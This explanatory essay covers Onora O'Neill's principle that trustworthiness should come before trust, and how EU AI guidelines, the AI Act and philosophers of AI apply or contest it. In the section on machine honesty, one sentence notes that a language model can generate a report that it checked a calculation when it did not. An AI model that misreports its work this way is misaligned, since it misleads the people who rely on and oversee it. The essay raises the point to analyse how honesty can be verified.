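# Onora O'Neill's principle of trustworthiness before trust, and its use in AI

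## What did O'Neill argue about trust and trustworthiness?

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has defended the principle of "trustworthiness before trust" since the early 2000s. Governments, companies and professions often say they want more public trust. O'Neill argues that they should first deserve it, then give people good enough evidence to trust those who deserve it and refuse those who do not. O'Neill is from Northern Ireland and writes on ethics, political philosophy and Kant. She was principal of Newnham College, Cambridge, from 1992 to 2006, has sat in the House of Lords without a party since 2000, and chaired the UK's Equality and Human Rights Commission from 2012 to 2016.

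To trust another party is to count on them, without a guarantee, to do what they say or are supposed to do. They are trustworthy in a given matter if they deserve that trust. Reliance is broader than trust, because people rely on anything whose output or performance they act on, whether or not they trust it. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished the two by how people feel when things go wrong. As the entry *Trust* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a broken alarm clock can disappoint its owner but cannot betray them. Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus some further factor. They disagree about what that factor is, which is one reason they also disagree about trust in machines. O'Neill distinguishes reliance from trust less strictly, and often moves from what people rely on to what they trust.

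### The "crisis of trust"

In 2002 O'Neill used the BBC's Reith Lectures, an annual series of radio talks, to question whether Britain faced a deepening crisis of trust and whether more accountability and transparency would solve it. Around 2000, British journalists, sociologists and politicians spoke of such a crisis. Polls showed low trust in politicians, business and the press, and the news regularly reported failures by hospitals, exam boards and companies. Most commentators called for more accountability and transparency, although over the previous two decades British governments had already set targets for schools, hospitals, universities and police forces, and ranked many of them in league tables.

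O'Neill argues that checks cannot remove the need for trust. Auditors check accounts, examiners check candidates and the police check suspects, but any of these checkers could also be untrustworthy, and so could anyone appointed to check them. O'Neill (2002) writes in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that people who have guarantees or proofs do not need to trust. They need trust when they lack proof, so they will sometimes misplace it. No amount of control can remove that risk, so people have to place their trust carefully.

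O'Neill thinks polls are a poor guide to how people decide whom to trust. A pollster asks whether you trust doctors, but a sensible person would want to know which doctor, and for what. O'Neill might trust her own doctor with a sore throat but not a heart attack, or her bank with a current account but not her life savings. Anyone who answers the pollster has to average over these distinctions. In a 2009 lecture on auditing, she distinguished attitudes from judgements. An attitude is a uniform response to a type, such as "journalists", which a person can hold without any evidence, while a judgement separates one case from another and can be wrong about them. A 2007 Ipsos MORI poll, which O'Neill cites in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, measured attitudes to whole professions and found that 90% of respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, while 18% trusted journalists to do so.

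People often act as if they trust the institutions they tell pollsters they distrust. They drink tap water, take prescribed medicines and complain when the hospital delays an operation. People who say they do not trust the police still call them when there is trouble. O'Neill concluded in 2002 that Britain had a "culture of suspicion", but that nobody had shown that people had actually withdrawn their trust.

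O'Neill herself raised the objection that people may rely on these institutions because they must. In *New cynics will never flourish*, an admiring review of the published lectures, the philosopher Mary Warnock (2002) described the public as placing its trust in professionals "perforce", since a person with appendicitis has little choice but to see a surgeon. O'Neill answers by looking at cases where people can opt out. People who really mistrust the water company can buy bottled water or boil their tap water, and few do. She grants that where nobody can opt out, behaviour is equally poor evidence of trust and of mistrust.

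Continued use is weaker evidence of trust than O'Neill needs. Opting out takes money and effort, so someone with real misgivings about tap water may go on drinking it because the alternative is a nuisance. That person relies on the water but does not necessarily trust it, and O'Neill's argument is somewhat weakened because she does not clearly distinguish reliance from trust. She is still right that polls do not establish that people trust less than they did, and that polls could not establish that professionals deserve less trust, because nobody knows how much misconduct went undetected in the past.

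### A claim, an aim and a task

In June 2013 O'Neill condensed the argument into a short TED talk, *What we don't understand about trust*. She rejected three common views, which she called a claim, an aim and a task. The claim is that trust has declined. She answered that people still mistrusted the groups they had mistrusted twenty years earlier, chiefly journalists and politicians, and still placed high trust in judges and nurses. She added that she might trust a certain primary school teacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus, a distinction that a general question about trusting "teachers" cannot capture.

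O'Neill argued that the aim should be well-placed trust, which means using evidence to trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy. She called the aim of having more trust stupid. Her example was Bernard Madoff, the American financier who ran a huge investment fraud. The people who gave him their savings had too much trust. It is also a mistake to distrust the trustworthy. In the auditing lecture, O'Neill compared Madoff's investors with parents who refused the MMR vaccine (against measles, mumps and rubella) because they mistakenly believed it was more dangerous than measles.

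If that is the aim, a person deciding whether to trust has to judge trustworthiness. O'Neill gave three tests for it: whether the other party is competent in the matter at hand, honest, and reliable. Someone can fail one test and pass the others. She has friends who are competent and honest, but she would not ask them to post a letter, because they forget. Other friends are sure of abilities they do not have. Her 2009 list had a fourth item, motivation, which she dropped from the talk without comment. The omission matters in a case like Madoff's, where asking what the other party stands to gain can help an investor judge their honesty.

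Evidence that other people trust somebody cannot replace these tests. O'Neill's example in 2009 was the advertiser's claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong, when in fact they can be. Direct evidence is also harder to get than it seems, for a reason she considers fundamental. Untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy, because a fraud that everyone can detect fails at once.

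The third commonplace is the task of rebuilding trust. O'Neill objects that trust is given by other people, so an institution cannot produce it for itself. The institution can be trustworthy, and it can offer what she calls usable evidence of that, meaning evidence that the people who must decide can find, understand and check. Her example is the shop where she buys her socks, which takes them back without questions and returns the money. This makes the shop vulnerable to her, and she counts that as very good evidence, because a shop that sold bad socks would lose money on refunds. She can judge this evidence without knowing anything about knitting. Its value depends on the shop's record of giving refunds, since a dishonest shop could also advertise a returns policy.

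### What counts as evidence

Governments had tried to supply evidence of trustworthiness on a large scale, through targets, indicators and published rankings. O'Neill thinks much of this made matters worse. Officials choose indicators because they are easy to measure, then attach money and reputation to them. If one exam board sets easier papers, a school has reason to switch to it even if the syllabus is worse. A hospital has reason to start with the procedures that shorten its waiting list fastest, whatever the medical priorities. A midwife told her that the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby. The public then blames professionals for responding to incentives as the government required. League tables also mislead readers, because counting exam passes treats a pass in every subject as equal, which few people believe.

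O'Neill's second argument against targets, based on their results, is weaker. She argues that accountability grew for decades while reported trust fell, and in 2009 she was astonished that so few researchers had looked into why. She noted that the common response was to recommend more accountability. But the claim that trust fell comes from the polls she tells others to discount, and by 2013 she was saying that they showed little decline over time. She makes the argument more carefully in the Reith Lectures, where she judges the reformers by their own promise that trust would revive. The incentives that targets create are a better basis for the case against them, because that argument does not depend on polls.

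Transparency was the other popular remedy for mistrust. O'Neill argued that it reduces secrecy but does not stop deception, which is what destroys trust. Families and friends keep many things from one another and still trust one another, and patients trust doctors partly because doctors keep secrets. Publication sometimes encourages deception. A head teacher who knows that others will read a reference writes something bland, and an official who expects disclosure may distort the truth. Readers also receive masses of unsorted documents, from which they can learn little unless they already trust whoever sorts them.

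She overstates this when she suggests that secrecy may not damage trust. By her own account, people place trust well when they can trace a claim to its source and run some checks on that source. That requires openness about who said what and on what grounds. Her argument is a reason to avoid bulk disclosure, but not disclosure that helps people trace claims.

O'Neill proposed intelligent accountability in place of targets and bulk disclosure. Institutions would keep some freedom to govern themselves in ways that suit their work, within a framework of financial and other reporting. They would explain their successes and failures to independent judges with the time and experience to assess them. The judges would then give a substantive report on the work instead of reducing it to a standard set of scores.

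In her 2009 lecture, O'Neill added that any such system must give professionals a reason to perform well and give outsiders a basis for deciding whether to trust them. A system can do the first and fail at the second. Her example is the medical consent form, which holds doctors to account and protects them from liability, but which many patients cannot understand. A short, honest explanation might earn more trust while falling below the official standard. She said little about how to build a better system, only that it would differ from one field to another. This is the least developed part of her account, and a minister who accepted everything she says about league tables would still not know what to replace them with.

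### Later writings, and whether they discuss AI

Her later work keeps the principle and addresses a new obstacle: people online often cannot tell who is speaking to them. Writing for *The WorldPost* after the Brexit referendum, O'Neill (2017) argued that digital media had left people less able to judge whether claims are honest, competent and reliable, the same three tests she had used before. She blamed the disruption of older practices more than the technology. Printing caused similar confusion until laws and customs established the responsibilities of authors, printers and publishers.

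In *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018), O'Neill finds it puzzling that so much research on trust, including polling, studies generic attitudes without assessing whether the people trusted deserve it. Such research is little help to anyone trying to place trust well, but it does help those who want to influence the public, which she thinks explains why political parties like polls.

In a note to her lecture *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age* (2019), O'Neill allows one exception to her suspicion of rankings. Consumer ratings can help people to place trust if the raters are a representative sample and the product is standardised, which schools and doctors are not. The literature she cites in the lecture covers large platforms, the decline of journalism, surveillance and disinformation.

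The fullest of these works is *A Philosopher Looks at Digital Communication* (2021). Its opening chapter, *Presuppositions of Communication*, sets three conditions for any communication to succeed. Recipients must be able to access it, understand it and assess it. Digital technology has greatly extended access, but it has often made assessment harder, because senders can hide or falsify a message's origin and readers may have no way to check a message that is easy to find and read. This account makes the idea of usable evidence more exact and explains why more information can leave people less able to judge.

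O'Neill writes in the first chapter of her book that she will not discuss the ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence or machine learning, or those that arise in designing software or choosing algorithms. Her reason is that ethical standards apply to activities, not to tools. People use tables for dinners and for paperwork, and nobody would think of "table ethics" as a subject. Her subject is communication between human senders and human recipients. Those who apply her principle to AI are therefore extending an argument she made about people and institutions, and they have to defend the extension themselves.

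### Can trust come first?

Parents sometimes leave a teenager in charge of the house even though they think the teenager may well let them down. They hope that being trusted will eventually make the child more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes theories, from Karen Jones and from Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit among others, in which a trustworthy person treats being counted on as a reason to come through. On this view, trust can help produce the conduct that justifies it, so O'Neill seems wrong to put trustworthiness first. Simpson (2023), in *The Value of Trust*, adds that such a reason can be more durable than a threat, because people who comply out of fear stop once they find a way to escape, but those who have accepted someone's trust still have a reason to come through.

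O'Neill can accept most of this, and to some extent she already has. She warned in 2002 that constant suspicion might make professionals cynical, which would give the public real grounds for mistrust. If suspicion can make people less trustworthy, trust can presumably make them more so. Her "before" concerns what a person should judge when deciding whether to trust, and it leaves open whether that trust later affects the other person's trustworthiness. Even the parents are making a judgment, because they know their child and have some idea of how the child responds to being counted on. Jones allows that trust does not have this effect on someone who is indifferent or has ill will. Madoff's investors counted on him, for example, and their trust gave him the opportunity to defraud them. Trust also does not make people competent, at least not quickly, so the teacher who drives badly does not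 drive better because the school lets her drive the minibus.

The effect also depends on the trusted party knowing that a particular person is counting on them, which is common in families and rare between a water company and its customers. Simpson takes the value of trusting relationships seriously but still concludes that people should normally base their trust on the evidence.

The objection that more trust is a reasonable aim seems to have stronger support in research on whole societies. In the studies Simpson surveys, people who agree that "most people can be trusted" report better health and greater happiness, and high-trust countries have more growth and less corruption. But these correlations may reflect trustworthiness at least as much as trust, because people who live among honest neighbours have good reason to agree. One of the studies Simpson cites, by Butler and colleagues, found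 that too much trust lowers income, as O'Neill would expect.

### Who judges the evidence?

The other objection is that gathering evidence of trustworthiness can itself require trust. Few patients can assess a surgical technique, so they ask a doctor, which means trusting the doctor. *Expertise and the Ethics of Trust*, by Baghramian and Panizza, treats dependence on experts as involving trust from the start. If judging trustworthiness always requires some earlier trust, nobody can follow the order that "trustworthiness before trust" describes.

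O'Neill concedes in the Reith Lectures that informed consent presupposes trust, because people must already trust before they can assess what they are told. Intelligent accountability also presupposes trust, since the public must accept the verdict of knowledgeable judges. Her best reply is that lay people can often judge something easier than the expert question. A shopper who knows little about computers can look at the specification, the brand and the guarantee. A saver can notice that a bank makes mistakes and cannot answer sensible questions. People also start by asking a few questions and extending a little trust, then revise it after seeing what happens. None of this gives certainty, which she never promised, but someone who starts with a little unproven trust and corrects it is far better off than someone who trusts blindly.

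The reply works where people see results soon or where the other party has put something at stake, as with the socks. It works much less well where harm is slow, rare or hard to trace to its cause. O'Neill's hard case in 2002 was a parent deciding whether to vaccinate a child. The parent cannot learn by trial and error, no refund would make up for a wrong choice, and the parents who refused MMR also believed they had evidence. In 2009 she said that people in complex societies have to "find or construct" indirect ways of judging. Parents cannot construct these themselves, so for questions of this kind the institutions that want to be believed have to do it.

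## Do the EU's guidelines and AI Act follow the principle?

Since 2018 the European Union has tried to specify what would make AI worthy of trust, first in voluntary guidelines and then in law. The guidelines don't cite O'Neill, but they come close to her principle because they put trustworthiness first and say developers should demonstrate it. But the EU also values trust because it expects people to use AI more if they trust it, and it has done less to give the public evidence that people can check for themselves.

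### The expert group and its guidelines

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) and asked it for ethics guidelines and policy recommendations. Of its 52 members, 23 represented companies, 19 academia and 10 civil society. They included several philosophers and people from Google, Airbus, SAP, a consumer organisation and the European trade union confederation. The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and published the final text on 8 April 2019. Smuha (2019), the lawyer who coordinated the group's work, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that it aimed to give developers steps they could carry out, rather than just another list of principles.

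The guidelines therefore run from the abstract to the concrete. Trustworthy AI has three components: it is lawful, ethical and robust, because even a well-meant system can do harm if it works badly. The draft had only two, and the group separated law from ethics after commenters complained that it had confused them. Next come four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means that people can find out what a system is for and how it reaches its decisions. From these the group derived seven requirements, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page sets out in brief:

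- oversight: people can supervise the system and make informed decisions of their own
- robustness: the system is secure, accurate and reliable, and has a fallback plan if something goes wrong
- privacy: the organisation protects personal data and controls its quality and who has access to it
- transparency: people know that they are dealing with AI, and what it can and cannot do
- fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone, including disabled people
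- social and environmental well-being: the system benefits society, including future generations, and does not neglect the environment
- accountability: someone answers for the results, auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can seek redress

The last layer is an assessment list of questions for organisations that build or deploy AI. The draft list included questions about whether outsiders would audit the system, whether a self-learning system had a stop button, and whether users had been told the product's limitations. More than 350 stakeholders took part in a pilot, according to the Commission's page *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group issued a revised list in July 2020.

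The group used "trustworthy" for AI that is good in every respect it cared about, which is much broader than O'Neill's use of the word for trustworthiness in a particular matter. Robustness is close to her competence and reliability, and transparency has something to do with honesty, but environmental well-being is separate. A radiologist could rightly trust a system to read scans even if it used an indefensible amount of electricity.

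### From "trust" to "trustworthiness"

At its first workshop, the group asked what it would mean to have "trusted" AI that helps European businesses succeed, according to the European Commission's *European AI Alliance input for the first workshop of the AI HLEG*. By December the guidelines' title used "Trustworthy AI" instead, but the text still alternated between being trusted and deserving trust. Before April, the group shifted several sentences towards deserving trust.

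| Subject | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| What people need before they develop and use AI | "Trust is a prerequisite" | "Trustworthiness is a prerequisite" |
| What must be "demonstrably worthy of trust" | AI | AI systems and the human beings behind them |
| What good system architecture should achieve | a system "perceived as trustworthy" | a system "trustworthy and perceived as such" |
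| What auditors contribute to | "laymen's acceptance of the technology" | the "trustworthiness of the technology" |

The change about auditors is the most telling. By the draft's standard, an audit succeeds if it makes the public accept a technology, even a bad one, whereas for O'Neill an audit of bad technology should lead people to refuse it.

The versions still differ less than the table suggests. AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) already followed the sentence about trust with a demand that AI be demonstrably worthy of it, and the draft's conclusion made people's confidence depend on the technology being trustworthy. The group wrote as if trust and trustworthiness would occur together, though it did not propose to win trust by deception. O'Neill's work is largely about cases where one occurs without the other.

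Smuha comes closest to giving a reason for the change. Some critics objected that trust belongs to relationships between people, so it makes no sense to speak of trusting a machine. The group responded by adding a paragraph explaining that Trustworthy AI also concerns the people and processes around a system. This explains the phrase "the human beings behind them" but not the new first sentence, because anyone who finds it odd to trust a machine will find it just as odd to call one trustworthy. The group may simply have changed its wording to match the title.

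Neither version cites O'Neill, so nothing suggests that her work prompted the change. The final glossary adds a definition of trust from Keng Siau and Weiyu Wang's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, and Robotics* (2018), an article in a business technology journal. It defines trust as a set of beliefs about another party's benevolence, competence, integrity and predictability, or a willingness to depend on that party in a risky situation, or both.

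Three of those beliefs match O'Neill's tests of competence, honesty and reliability fairly well, and benevolence is close to motivation, which she dropped from her list after 2009. But the glossary defines trust as a state of mind, while O'Neill's tests are about whether the other party actually has those qualities. Madoff's investors presumably believed that he was benevolent, competent, honest and predictable. The glossary's definition correctly implies that they trusted him, but it does not help anyone see that they should not have.

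### Trust as a means to uptake

The group's interest in trust was partly economic. In the draft, the AI HLEG wrote that ethical AI would "generate user trust" and so help AI spread. It listed "trust optimization towards users" among the good purposes AI could serve, and hoped to use ethics to inspire "a unique brand of AI". In both versions, the group warned that people may be slow to adopt AI that is not demonstrably worthy of trust.

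The telecoms industry association ETNO welcomed a European approach that would strengthen users' trust and might become a competitive advantage for products made in Europe. But Germany's Protestant Church, the Evangelische Kirche in Deutschland, warned in its *Comments on draft ethics guidelines on AI* (2019) that the phrase about a brand could be read as making ethics a tool for goals already chosen.

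The Commission kept the emphasis on trust even after the group had moved to trustworthiness. On the day the final guidelines appeared, it published a policy paper on them titled *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In its White Paper of February 2020, a step towards legislation, it proposed an "ecosystem of trust" that would give citizens the confidence to take up AI, which is the task O'Neill had rejected in 2013.

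It is reasonable to hope that good products will sell. The shop that refunds O'Neill's socks presumably hopes so too, and its refunds are still evidence that it is trustworthy. But using uptake as the measure of success causes problems. If a hospital rejects an unreliable diagnostic system, O'Neill would say it was right to withhold its trust, but adoption statistics would count it the same as a hospital that rejected a good system out of prejudice. A government that looks only at those statistics will be tempted to persuade both hospitals to adopt the systems.

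The guidelines do contain the better aim of giving people realistic expectations of a system. The draft told developers to explain a system's capabilities and limitations for this purpose. People with realistic expectations will sometimes decide not to use a system.

### Metzinger's criticism

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, sharply criticised the guidelines three weeks before the final text appeared. In *AI at the service of society*, his slides for a panel at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) called them short-sighted and "strongly industry-dominated", and pointed out that only four of the 52 experts were philosophers. He defined "ethics-washing" as cultivating ethical debate to delay, avoid or replace regulation, and called for binding rules made through a full democratic process. In a newspaper article in April 2019, he called trustworthy AI a marketing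 narrative invented by industry and said that only people can be trustworthy.

His most specific complaint was that the guidelines no longer contained any "red lines", uses of AI that would be ruled out whatever the benefits. An earlier, leaked draft did list applications that should not happen in the EU at all, according to *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines* by the law firm Freshfields. The published draft had only "critical concerns", including mass scoring of citizens and lethal autonomous weapons, and the group admitted that it could not agree how serious they were.

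Smuha replies that industry could not have dictated the result. The group adopted the guidelines by consensus, any member could have written a dissenting opinion, and all of them, including Metzinger, signed. On the most disputed points, such as whether to mention the risks of artificial general intelligence, opinions often did not depend on whether members came from companies, academia or civil society. She also rejects the charge of ethics-washing. The Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, many existing laws already applied to AI, and the same experts recommended in June 2019 that the EU explore binding rules for the critical concerns.

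The argument from consensus is weaker than it looks. Consensus stops one faction from imposing its views, but it also gives everyone a reason to drop whatever a determined faction opposes, so red lines are easily lost. The group kept a partial substitute in its final text, a rule that developers should not go ahead with a system in its existing form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. Metzinger acknowledged that such cases can arise, but the rule relies on developers to recognise them.

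Events have supported Smuha's view on ethics-washing. Five years after the guidelines, the EU adopted a binding law that bans some uses of AI, including certain kinds of social scoring, although it exempts military systems, including autonomous weapons. The guidelines did not prevent regulation and probably helped prepare for it. Metzinger himself had called them an excellent first step, much better than anything China or the United States had.

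### The AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, adopts the group's vocabulary. Its first article makes the link between trustworthiness and uptake part of the law's stated purpose, which is to improve the internal market and "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy" AI, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Recital 27, in the explanatory preamble, cites the 2019 guidelines and describes their seven requirements as non-binding principles. Other recitals justify the duties on high-risk systems, and the checks before sale, as ways to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness". The Act's long list of definitions does not include "trustworthy".

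The Act instead bases most of its rules on risk. It bans a few practices, imposes detailed duties on high-risk systems such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, requires disclosure for some others, such as chatbots, and leaves most AI alone. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". They must also keep technical documentation, give instructions to the organisations that use the system, allow for human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and robustness. The oversight duties also cover people's over-reliance on these systems.

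The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans and its definition of AI systems have applied since 2 February 2025, as Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC (2025), notes. Duties for providers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The Commission had kept the word "trustworthy" for these models too, and its consultation on their code of practice was titled "Trustworthy General Purpose AI", according to ALLAI's *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024). The Act originally set August 2026 for most of the high-risk rules and August 2027 for the rules on AI built into products already covered by other EU safety laws. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone these two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, mainly because the technical standards were not ready.

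While the Act was still a proposal, the legal scholars Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt criticised its reliance on risk, arguing in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2023) that the EU conflates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risks. They reviewed research on trust in institutions and in public-sector AI, and concluded that the EU has a simplistic idea of trust and oversells what its regulation can do. People's trust may not match how trustworthy the systems are, so they could distrust a system that has passed every check or trust one they should not.

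Suppose a welfare office uses a system that wrongly flags a small share of claimants for fraud. A regulator may find that error rate acceptable because claimants can appeal. But a claimant wants to know whether the office is honest about its errors and competent at correcting them, and they can't tell that from the error rate alone.

In the EU's defence, a law has to set thresholds, and it is much easier to set them for risk than for honesty. Laux and colleagues hold that institutions can enforce trustworthiness through contracts and audits backed by sanctions, but that nobody can force people to trust. The Act also sorts AI largely by its intended use, which fits O'Neill's insistence on asking what someone is being trusted to do. The criticism from Laux and colleagues therefore applies more to the EU's promises than to its requirements. A system that satisfies the Act has met a legal minimum,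 and officials who call it "trustworthy" encourage people to stop asking questions that meeting the minimum does not answer.

### Are these checks more box-ticking?

The expert group saw the danger that O'Neill had found in targets. In its draft, it warned that Trustworthy AI "is not about ticking boxes" and described it as a continuous process of finding requirements and improving results. It repeated the warning in the final text. Most of the questions on the assessment list are also too open-ended to work as targets. Nobody ranks companies by their answers to "Who is accountable if things go wrong?", so a company gains little by distorting its work to improve its answers.

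The list also fails because developers and deployers fill it in about themselves, and nobody has to publish the answers or have them reviewed independently. A company that answers honestly can learn a good deal, but its answers may look no better than a dishonest company's. One question in the draft list, whether the public can access and understand information about a product's risks, comes close to what O'Neill wants. But people also need to be able to check that information, and a company's description of its own risks does not let them do so.

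The AI Act legally requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale, and providers that don't comply face heavy fines. They therefore have something to lose, which O'Neill treats as good evidence of trustworthiness when outsiders can see it. But for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, providers carry out the assessment themselves. Independent bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and products, such as medical devices, that already needed outside approval. Only these bodies resemble the knowledgeable judges in O'Neill's account of intelligent accountability, and even they don't have to give the public a readable report. The CE mark, which also appears on products such as toys, shows buyers that a system has passed but not how well it did.

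Nobody has much experience of these assessments yet, so any judgement has to rest on their design. In RAi UK's white paper *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written with a European industry association, researchers and practitioners who work on AI assurance warn that compliance assessments could become box-ticking, that audits cost more than many small firms can afford, and that there are still no clear mechanisms for approving the assessors. The last concern is O'Neill's old problem of who checks the checkers.

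The Act gives people outside the industry some evidence. Many high-risk systems must appear in a public database with a description of their purpose and basic operation. People subject to certain decisions, such as a refusal of credit, can ask the organisation responsible to explain clearly what part AI played. This explanation is more useful than the database entry, because the applicant knows her own circumstances and can notice when the lender has got them wrong. But she cannot tell from one case whether the system treats other applicants fairly. She needs somebody independent to examine many cases and report the results in terms she can follow, and the Act does not guarantee such a report.

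## Can an AI system be trustworthy, or only the people behind it?

A hospital that wants an AI system to detect skin cancer can test it on photographs of moles that doctors have already diagnosed. The share of cancers it finds and the share of harmless moles it clears measure its competence. Testing it at other hospitals and on other patients shows whether it is reliable. It may not be, because some of these systems do significantly worse on dark skin, as Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*.

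Honesty, the other quality O'Neill looks for, is harder to find in a machine. An honest person tries to say what they believe. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high is inaccurate but not dishonest. Language models are less clear-cut, because a model can generate a report that it has checked a calculation when it has not. Developers can compare such reports with a log of what the model did, and a user may only need to know how often the two match. But honesty in the ordinary sense requires someone who means what they say, and it is disputed whether a language model means anything.

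### The case that people can only rely on AI

Some philosophers conclude that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues for this by comparing three theories of trust. In all three, trusting someone means having confidence in them, thinking them competent and being vulnerable to what they do. A passenger can relate to a self-driving car in this way. But the affective theory also requires the trusted party to act out of goodwill, moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. The normative theory requires them to be committed to doing what they ought to do, and to deserve blame if they fail. Ryan holds that AI feels nothing and is not a proper target of blame, so it cannot betray anyone and does not meet the conditions of either theory.

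The rational theory is less demanding, and AI can satisfy it, because it treats trust as a prediction that the other party will do what is expected. Ryan answers that this is only reliance, using an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff well because he fears legal sanctions. Women who know this can rely on him, but they do not trust him, and if he stopped treating them well, they would be disappointed but not betrayed. Ryan limits his argument to systems built for specific tasks. It applies equally to today's general-purpose models if they also lack feelings and responsibility, since the ability to do more tasks does not give them either.

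*Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) reaches the same conclusion about medicine. Hatherley contrasts a burglar who merely relies on a homeowner to leave at nine every Monday with a patient who trusts the doctor who has treated his chronic illness for 15 years. He considers two explanations of the difference, that the trusted party has the right motives or that the trust places an obligation on them. AI has no motives, he argues, and it cannot bear an obligation. If a system's wrong diagnosis leads to a death, people blame the designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital. He worries that doctors will have to defer to AI once it outperforms them, and that patients will then lose part of a valuable relationship. But he sets aside trust in institutions, so his argument does not apply to a patient who trusts the hospital to choose its systems well.

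In *AI & Global Governance*, a blog post for the United Nations University, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2018) defines trust as a relationship between peers. On her account, AI is a set of techniques for developing software, so its only peers are other such techniques, which do not trust anything. The premise that trust requires peers is too strong, since small children trust their parents.

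She also argues that nobody should need to trust AI, because engineers can build it for accountability. They can log who wrote the code, what data they used and how they tested the system, and courts can hold a company liable if it cannot show that it took care. She points out that after each death involving a driverless car, the public learned within a week what the car had detected and why it acted as it did. She warns that companies could escape liability by blaming the software, and calls AI with legal personhood "the ultimate shell company".

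O'Neill would presumably welcome the liability, but her point about auditors also applies to the logs, because the public has to trust whoever keeps or checks them. Bryson's proposal moves trust from the machine to people, who can at least lose something if they abuse it.

### Can a machine have obligations?

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, object that theories of trustworthiness based on goodwill or character are too centred on humans. People already ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and the answer can be yes or no even if the car has no psychology. They argue that being trustworthy means being disposed to fulfil one's obligations, and that a machine's obligations come from its functions.

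Simion and Kelp explain this with hearts and knives. A heart's function is to pump blood, because pumping blood helped our ancestors survive, which is part of why hearts still exist. So a heart ought to pump blood, and one that doesn't is malfunctioning. They call a function with this sort of history "etiological". A knife has one too, since knives still exist partly because they have been good at cutting. A knife also has a design function, which comes from what its maker intended. If the two conflict, the etiological function takes priority.

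This ranking explains why a badly designed system can be less trustworthy even when it works as its designers intended. Suppose a company designs a cancer-detection system that cannot recognise the simplest tumours. Hospitals go on using cancer-detection systems because they find tumours, so this one fails an obligation and is less trustworthy than an ordinary system. For Simion and Kelp, an AI system is maximally trustworthy in a task if it has the strongest possible disposition to meet its function-based obligations in that task. Other systems are more or less trustworthy depending on how close they come to this, and the context determines how close is enough to call a system "trustworthy" outright.

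The account also gives a reason for including or excluding items on lists like the EU's seven requirements. A credit-scoring system should be explainable, because rejected applicants need to know how to improve their scores. Simion and Kelp think a diagnostic system need not explain much to patients, because few would understand the explanation.

In *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, Carter (2023) challenges Simion and Kelp to say which kinds of function create the obligations that a trustworthy AI system must meet. The cancer system's function is to represent the world accurately. The function of YouTube's recommender system is to keep people watching, and that of AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system, is to write useful code. If only functions of accurate representation create the relevant obligations, AlphaCode cannot be trustworthy however good its code is. If every function creates them,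 YouTube's recommender is maximally trustworthy as long as it keeps people watching, even by showing them conspiracy theories.

In *Trustworthy AI*, their reply to critics, Kelp and Simion (2024) accept that every function counts. They say the recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, which is not its function. They compare it to a trustworthy gang member who promptly carries out the murders his boss orders. Moral rules still apply to the people who decide whether and how to use the recommender.

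The reply is consistent, and it fits O'Neill's view that someone is always trustworthy in some particular matter. But the gang member is trustworthy to his boss, while his victims have no reason to trust him. Similarly, YouTube can count on the recommender to hold viewers' attention, but a viewer wants to know whether the recommendations are worth watching. An account based on functions needs to specify whose purposes the function serves. O'Neill's three tests have the same gap because they leave out motivation.

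Kelp and Simion argue that because norms apply to AI, people are entitled to expect it to work, and not just predict that it will. On their view, this may even make it possible for AI to betray someone. But the buyer of a new washing machine is also entitled to one that works, and the seller owes her that. If it breaks, she complains to the shop, and saying that the machine broke an obligation doesn't give her anyone else to complain to.

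### A separate kind of trust for AI

Zanotti and colleagues defend the EU's phrase "Trustworthy AI" in a different way. They set out the argument against it in two premises:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, has goodwill or adheres to moral obligations towards the person who trusts it.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.

Metzinger's complaint that only people can be trustworthy is an argument of this type. Zanotti and colleagues accept the second premise for current AI, but hold that the first is true only of trust between people. They propose a separate notion of trust in AI that shares a core with trust between people. Both kinds of trust require reliability, but reliability is not enough, and both offer a vulnerable person some ethical assurance. This assurance comes from motives and obligations in the case of people, and from features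 such as fairness, transparency and human oversight in the case of AI.

Their practical reason is that they want a word that covers other faults as well as inaccuracy, and they think "reliable" is too narrow. A skin-cancer system, for example, may score very well in tests but still fail patients from groups missing from its training data, or give a diagnosis that nobody can explain. They add that stretching "reliable" to include ethics might encourage people to treat ethical problems as purely technical ones.

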